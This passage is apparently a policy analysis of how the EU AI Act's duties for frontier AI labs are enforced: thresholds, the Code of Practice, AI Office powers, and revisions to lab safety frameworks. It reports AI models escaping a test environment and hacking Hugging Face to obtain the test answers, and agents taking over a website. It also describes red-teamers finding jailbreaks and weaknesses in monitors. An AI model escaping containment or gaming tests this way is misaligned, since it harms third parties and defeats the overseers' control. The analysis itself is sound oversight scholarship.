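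The American planning laws seem to have worked without independent checks or penalties for high releases. This is probably because firms save money when they waste less solvent, so a plan can lead them to do what already benefits them. That would also explain why the effect faded. If so, there is little reason to expect a plan to work when the safeguard costs the firm money and the benefits go to other people.

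In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules suit industries in which firms differ greatly and regulators find results hard to measure. But regulators could measure some of the results they now leave unmeasured. City officials could recalculate an impact ratio if employers had to hand over the data, and an auditor can open test accounts on a platform and record what its algorithm recommends. Neither would need to check everything. The researchers in Gujarat re-checked one reading in five, and they estimated that the whole reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment.

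## The EU AI Act's duties for frontier models and their enforcement

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable AI models mainly by requiring their developers to write plans, run tests and file reports. A *frontier lab*, a company that develops such models, must look for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. The Act sets no measurable limit on how dangerous a model may be, so it resembles the American planning laws for factories more than an exhaust standard. The AI Office can also test a model itself, much as college staff in Gujarat re-checked what auditors had reported. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and in the first four months it used that power only to ask questions.

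### Which models the duties cover

The heaviest duties apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic steps of arithmetic, to train it. Engineers often estimate the number for a language model as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

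where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the line. With half as much text it would fall below.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The Commission was reviewing the threshold in spring 2026. It can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

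The rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so an American lab's compliance for its European release is not a Brussels effect.

Separate rules in the Act cover *high-risk* uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. These rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in the Act's first major amendment. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the amendment came into force this summer. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* lists the new dates as December 2027 for uses in areas such as education, biometrics and migration, and August 2028 for AI in physical products. A company that sells hiring software in Europe thus gained 16 months, while frontier labs got no such delay for their models.

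### One model's path through the duties

An American lab that plans to release a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Labs plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notice will normally be due before the model is finished.

The Act describes the remaining duties in a few general sentences. The details are in the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A lab that signs the Code can show compliance with the Act by following the Code. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security is specific to models with systemic risk. The other two cover transparency and copyright.

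Under the Code, the lab writes a *safety framework* that explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches specified levels of capability. For example, a lab might commit not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until filters block such requests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that labs must also address the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control.

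The lab must then evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk and adds safeguards if the model falls short. It must also protect the model against theft, since a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the lab's filters.

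By the time it releases the model, the lab gives the AI Office a *model report* that sets out the tests, the results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It updates the report when those reasons no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The Act requires the lab to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

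Who can check each step varies a good deal:

| Step | What outsiders can see | What the AI Office gets | What rests on the lab's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Estimates of computing used | The notice | The actual amount of computing |
| Safety framework | Whatever version the lab publishes | The full text | Whether staff follow it |
| Evaluations | Some tests, if they repeat them on the released model | Methods and results | Whether the lab left out a bad result |
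| Safeguards | Those in the released product | A description of all of them | Those that apply only inside the lab |
| Security | Very little, unless a theft becomes public | A description | Whether the protection works |
| Model report | At most a summary | The full report | The judgement that the risk is acceptable |
| Incidents | What victims or the lab disclose | The lab's report | Incidents that nobody else has noticed |

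The third column depends heavily on the fourth, because the AI Office mostly reads what the lab has written. Article 55 of the Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets, so academics can't screen model reports the way they could screen thousands of websites for cookie banners.

Safeguards in the released product are the main exception. Anyone with an account can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record whether it refuses. This test won't show what the same model can do inside the lab with its filters off.

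### Who signed the Code and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and was still absent. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also absent.

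Since April, when the European Commission counted 28 full signatories, the list had lost eight names and gained one. None of the eight was a frontier lab, and most were little-known firms that had probably never trained a model near the threshold, so their absence is weak evidence about frontier labs' support for the Code.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. Meta therefore has to explain how its own methods satisfy the Act, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. For companies that have signed, the Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

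That arrangement gives officials a definite standard for judging a lab's conduct, which the Act's general wording does not. But officials who check a lab against the Code might come to accept a complete set of documents as evidence of safety, the pattern Edelman found in civil rights law. The Code allows this because a lab chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and only has to justify them.

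### What the AI Office can do

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on the labs to cooperate voluntarily. In May its officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask about Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and request access for the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had offered access to a model that could find and exploit security flaws, as LaCasse reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

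The European Commission can now demand a lab's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 91* of the AI Act requires each request to set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its advisory panel of independent scientists. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Unlike the re-checks in Gujarat, these evaluations can't come unannounced, because the AI Office has to request access and give its reasons.

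*Article 93* of the AI Act lists the measures the European Commission can request. It may ask a lab to fix its documentation or copyright policy, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask for new safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so the AI Office could not use this power if it never tested models.

A lawyer and a Commission official disagree about this last power. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that its powers end at fines. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier is closer to the text, but under Article 93 the Commission *requests*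 that the provider act, and the penalty for ignoring the request is a fine. Scannell is also right that a recall would achieve little once people can run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum is a smaller share of turnover than under the GDPR (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%).

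For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. Suppose the lab could earn an extra €150 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing a model early. If money were its only concern, it would do the tests only if it saw at least a 25% chance of being caught and fined the maximum. If it expected a lower fine, that chance would have to be higher. The lab would be caught only if someone at the AI Office noticed that the tests were missing.

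The Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office. Even if all of them joined that unit, it would have 74 people for the more than 30 companies the Commission questioned in August.

Information from inside the labs could make up for some of this. The Commission can interview a lab's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer can tell the AI Office that the lab dropped a test, which no model report would mention.

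### The breach of Hugging Face

The first serious test of these rules began shortly before the Commission's powers took effect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking.

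Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both informed them of their incidents before these became public, according to Foo. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report of another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026).

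So the labs did report, which is a better result than New York got from employers with its audit law. But Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and gone to the police, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in the breach. A lab has much more choice about whether to report an incident that no victim has noticed.

A lab may also fail to notice an incident. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, followed a talk that two OpenAI employees gave about the breach in August. He writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring system did not flag the behaviour that led to the breach, and that staff discovered it only while looking into an unrelated outage. A lab can report only the incidents it detects, so a lab with poor monitoring will have fewer to report.

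### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before their release, so companies and universities can experiment without preparing files for every prototype. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a model used only for research before its release falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably did not have to be reported, because the evaluation was internal and the model had not been released.

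The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents involving it. This seems the strongest reason for applying the Act to the breach, although a lab could reply that the tested copy differed from the product, for example in its safeguards. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a case involving only an unreleased model.

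The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run its test in a closed environment, but the models ended up on another company's servers. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an agent leaves the laboratory. The opposing argument is that a laboratory test remains a laboratory test even if containment fails.

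*Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires providers to assess and address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The plain wording covers testing. But the duty falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and if an unreleased model doesn't legally count as one, the duty may apply only once the model is on the market.

The Commission told MLex that a lab's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, give this view some support. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that when a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model usually counts as placed on the market. Purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights are an exception, but not for models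 with systemic risk. On this reading, the Act would cover an unreleased model that a lab's engineers use every day to write code, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that the lab has only tested.

The Commission intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this does not give companies enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such incidents. Legislators seem to have assumed that a model, like most products, could hurt the public only after release. A car being tested in a laboratory, for example, doesn't endanger people on the road. But the most demanding tests of a model's hacking ability take place before release, so a broad exemption would remove the duties when a lab knows least about what its model will do.

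### Four months of questions

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not simple. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. It now expected companies to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, written their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

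According to MLex, the AI Office sent requests about safety, security and model training to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It contacted companies across the industry before turning to the two labs behind the summer's incidents.

The AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. This was an encouraging sign, because the office could easily have accepted well-prepared paperwork. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November account of the questions by Rapporteur, a Brussels news service. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the labs had changed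 their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions are about conduct. The one about changes is especially useful because a lab's answer gives officials a specific statement they can check later. A misleading answer is punishable even if the testing exemption covers the incident.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that people familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission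 had not announced an evaluation of any model, a request to change or withdraw one, or a fine.

### Checking what the labs report

Critics want the AI Office to verify more of what labs tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on the labs' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

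Officials could check both kinds of claim without repeating all of a lab's work. They could compare the reported amount of computing with records from the data centre where the model was trained. They could also re-run a random fifth of the lab's safety tests, the same share that the researchers re-checked in Gujarat. If the lab did not know in advance which tests would be re-run, it would have a reason to report all of them honestly. This would take people who can run such tests, and the AI Office has recently appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work.

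Re-running tests would not settle everything, because a lab also decides how to score them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes how OpenAI measured the dangerous abilities of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it declined. If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 20 and fails 40, OpenAI's method gives a score of 60, while a lab that counts refusals as failures would report 40. OpenAI's method is the more cautious one, and OpenAI disclosed it, but nothing obliges other labs to do the same. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of such decisions and require every lab to state what it chose.

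Another proposal, from Hungary, would place EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones, even if the aircraft is not yet on sale.

The Commission responds that enforcement has begun and will escalate if necessary. Regnier said in September that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission was in close contact with both labs. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models, and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". The Commission also defends the voluntary Code, saying it gives companies more legal certainty and less paperwork than proving compliance in other ways.

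The law partly requires the AI Office to start with questions, since it can evaluate a model for compliance only when the information it has gathered is insufficient. Four months is also a short time for the Commission, whose first fine under the Digital Services Act came more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. But labs replace their models within months, while a platform such as X is still operating after two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while the Commission was still assessing the company's replies about GPT-5.6 Sol.

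## What frontier labs wrote, changed and did under the new rules

The leading frontier labs had safety frameworks before any law required them, so having one is weak evidence that the AI Act changed anything. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, while the Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Most labs sell the same models in Europe and elsewhere, so we can't compare models across markets the way we can compare early Californian cars with those sold in other states. The best remaining evidence is whether a document or practice was new when the law arrived, and what reason the company gave for it.

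### Frameworks older than the Code

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the frameworks first appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025, when the Code was still a draft. At a summit in Seoul the year before, companies had promised governments they would publish frameworks in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. That promise explains the timing better than the Act does.

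The labs also influenced the law. Anthropic writes that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for the EU rules.

The Code asked more of some labs than of others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) set the Code's measures on governance beside the frameworks that companies had published by autumn 2025:

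| What the Code asks for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body that oversees risk management | Board and an independent trust | Board committee | Internal councils | Unnamed leadership team | None identified |
| Audits | Of security | Of security | Mentioned only as an example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A way for staff to report concerns | Internal channels | Internal channels | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reports to government agencies |

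The Code largely codified what Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Meta and xAI had more to add to meet it, but Meta refused to sign. The table covers only what the frameworks contain, so it may miss a reporting channel that a company has but leaves out of its framework.

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that tests AI models, includes Mistral AI among the companies that made the Seoul promise but have not published a framework. Mistral has since signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework for any model in the Act's heaviest category. This may be the clearest case of the Act producing a document that would not otherwise exist, although outsiders can't read it.

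Labs did not always show that they had kept earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. On average, the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 supported 53% of the 30 items. For protecting models against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept good security secret would also score zero, so the figure measures disclosure as much as protection. The Code could help because a lab has to describe its security to the AI Office even if it tells the public nothing.

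### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

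These scores would look bad in an established industry, but the standard is demanding for a field only a few years old, so comparing the companies with each other is more informative. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their averages are 45% and 40%, but the combined score is 70%. For the real frameworks, the combined score was 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by copying commitments from each other's frameworks.

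The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also wrote almost nothing about how they would find risks that nobody had listed in advance. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and their measures against AI acting outside human control were mostly research plans.

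Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". It is hard for a regulator to show that a lab broke such a promise. The authors conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders who want to hold it to account. They scored what companies had written, and a lab may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

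### Changes that the changelogs missed

Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. To find out whether readers would notice, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that the company will, aims to or may do something. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the company tests, what result triggers action, or how firmly the company is bound. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

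Zhu calls the result the *silent revision rate* and calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (changes not mentioned + changes partly mentioned) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = changes not mentioned ÷ all material changes

Suppose a lab changes ten commitments and properly describes four of the changes in its changelog. For three more, it writes "we refined our testing thresholds" without saying whether they became stricter or looser. It leaves out the last three. The strict rate, which counts both the vague and the omitted changes, is 60%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the omitted ones, is 30%.

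Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts properly identified 140, partly mentioned 134 and omitted 118. The omission rate was therefore 64% if partial mentions count as omissions and 30% if they don't. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings made up just under half of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments, but also changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Counting changes can't show whether many small additions make up for one such loss.

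On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, they missed 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the topics of weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but were less likely to make a weakening clear. Zhu notes that this fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new parts.

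Two of the revisions suggest that regulation can weaken a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve, the interval in the Code, and said in its changelog that the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". In June 2026 xAI dropped a rule that it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That limit was very lax, but an outsider could have checked it. The replacement contains no number and refers to criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", wording close to the Code's.

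The study has several weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the first round of coding and all the repeat coding used to check it, and Anthropic's own frameworks were among those it judged. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced fell below the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about where "partly mentioned" begins, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

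The rates also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. The pooled figures also exclude the most open disclosures, five revisions for which Anthropic published a *redline* (a copy with every edit marked).

The Code requires a changelog with each update, but a vague one can satisfy it. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. In the meantime, the AI Office receives each new version from the labs that signed the Code, so its staff could compare the texts themselves.

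### Summaries of training data

The Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data is a better test of the law's effect, because the labs did not routinely publish one before. Every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in a public template describing its data sources, such as scraped websites, licensed collections and user data. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

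In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries and found five by 12 January 2026. None came from the major providers, although many of them had released updated models since the template appeared in July 2025.

Whether a missing summary broke the law depends on when the model was released. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025. A company that released a model in June 2025 therefore has until August 2027 to publish its summary. A model released in October 2025 needed one at once, but the Commission could not fine its provider until August 2026. The January count shows how little the major providers did when the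 duty applied but the Commission could not yet fine them. It doesn't show whether they began to comply once it could.

Legal risk is a more plausible reason for the delay than the work of filling in the template, which is only six pages long, because a list of sources can help a copyright holder sue. Frontier labs readily published frameworks that left most decisions to the labs, but held back a short form that other people could use against them. American website operators made a similar choice when they copied the GDPR's wording but reserved its rights for Europeans.

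A published summary can still be useless if it is vague. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote a checklist of 242 questions for judging a summary, including whether readers can find it and act on the information in it. The AI Office could use it to reject summaries that follow the template but don't inform readers.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Since December 2025 Anthropic has kept its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. The *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers California's new frontier AI law and other regulatory requirements, while the older *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the company believes it should do beyond them. When it published the framework, Anthropic wrote that the California law formalised what responsible labs already did and ensured that they could not abandon these commitments "quietly later".

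A separate compliance document could weaken safety if the company came to treat it as the only one that matters, but it could also strengthen a promise by giving it legal force. Anthropic's promises about security audits show both possibilities. The 2025 scaling policy called for plans that were expected to include independent checks of the company's risk assessment, audits of a sample of its controls, and attacks by well-known outside experts. Zhu found that the 2026 version dropped this passage. The compliance framework says more briefly that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them reviewed independently. This promise is less specific, but a regulator has more reason to ask about it.

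Anthropic has also changed its legal document, the compliance framework, to match its voluntary scaling policy. In July 2026 it changed the framework's threshold for AI that automates research, for this reason according to its changelog. The rule allows this because it lets a company choose its own thresholds, so a looser voluntary policy can lead to a looser legal one. Readers can't check the earlier changes, because Anthropic had withdrawn the framework's three previous versions by the time Zhu collected the documents.

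### The end of the pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its scaling policy. Under the previous version, if a model in training became too capable for the company's security, Anthropic would pause training until it had the required protection. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

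Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could greatly speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. The promise does not apply if even one close competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

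Williams and Freund at first criticised the change but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old promise already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without similar safeguards. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that would trigger expensive measures. The new version kept existing protections in place and added public *Risk Reports* every three to six months, which also cover some models used only inside the company.

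They still worry most that Anthropic judges its own progress. It must get outside review of a report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information. They also fear that other labs will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting. They argue persuasively that an honest policy is better than one the company would not follow, but this implies that the pause commitment had offered less protection than many readers believed.

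Anthropic explained at length in its announcement why it was abandoning the promise. But Zhu found that the announcement did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes, including 27 that it did not mention at all. One of those 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The AI Act did not prevent any of this, because the promise was voluntary. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must still base its decisions to develop and release a model on whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under its new scaling policy, Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the danger competitors already create. The AI Office has not yet ruled on whether such an argument can make a risk acceptable under the Code.

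### Outside testing and a delayed model

Some labs have let outsiders test safeguards that the public can't see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government institutes unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The institutes found ways around them, including prompts that worked against almost any restriction, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

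This testing went beyond paperwork, because the testers found faults and the labs fixed them. But it is weak evidence that the AI Act works, because the labs did the work on the filters in 2025, before the Commission could enforce the Act, and did it with institutes in Britain and the United States. The Code encourages such testing, so it may help the practice continue or spread to other labs.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic also slowed some of its work after its models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that these "temporary pace changes" were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious controls to prevent such incidents still seemed to be missing.

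The largest change came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than were in place at the time, and it wanted to protect the model's parameters better against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

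The company backed this with other sacrifices. It moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Outsiders can't easily confirm when a training run starts, but the company would find it hard to fake moving so many people in front of its own staff.

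Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision to meet a higher standard, not as a response to the law. Anthropic also had other reasons to act. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been the company's closest allies. The company had also just gone public, and its share price rose on the news, so the delay may have hurt it less than the loss of six weeks suggests. Amodei was also campaigning for legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the same essay called for mandatory outside testing and for the power to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. A company can argue more convincingly for imposing such a rule on its rivals if it has already slowed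 down itself.

European pressure may have contributed to the delay, which gave Anthropic a good answer to the AI Office's question about what it had changed after the summer's incidents. But no public statement connects the delay to that pressure, and the other explanations fit the timing equally well.

The delay also shows that Anthropic could slow down on its own, nine months after saying it could not promise to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met a stated security standard before it resumed training, but now Anthropic alone decides whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin in January.

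## Whether Europe's AI rules reach products and laws elsewhere

How far the AI Act reaches depends on which part of the product a lab has to change. Labs usually train one model and sell it worldwide, so when Anthropic postponed its next training run, it delayed the resulting model for customers everywhere. A European rule that changed the training would likewise change what people in Ohio or Kenya use. But a lab can cheaply give Europe a different filter, an extra on-screen notice or a later release date.

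### Early and late forks

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined this problem while the Act was still a draft. They call splitting a product into European and non-European versions *forking*. If the Act required different training data, a company would have to fork early and pay for training twice to offer a separate model elsewhere. If the Act only required a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the company could fork at the very end by checking the user's location and adding a line of text.

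Suppose a second training run costs $1 billion, while running a filter with two regional settings costs $5 million. A lab that must change its training for Europe will sell the changed model everywhere unless it would lose more than $1 billion elsewhere by doing so. A lab that only has to make its filter stricter will keep the looser setting elsewhere if it would lose more than $5 million there by using the strict one.

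Carmakers can also create separate regional versions of a car after it is built. After Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Siegmann and Anderljung also separate one-off costs from those that grow with the number of customers. A company can set up a risk management system once and use it worldwide. Human oversight may need more staff for each new market, so it is less likely to spread.

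Much of what the Act requires of frontier labs is testing, which a lab can do once on the model it sells everywhere. If a test reveals a danger, retraining the model benefits all its users, while adding a filter benefits only those in countries where the lab turns it on. A lab can also release a model in the United States before it has finished its European paperwork and met Europe's conditions.

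### The forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to spread through companies and other countries' laws. The table compares their main forecasts with what has happened since.

| Rule | Forecast for spread beyond the EU | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Perhaps, if companies had to redesign recommendation algorithms | No clear evidence |
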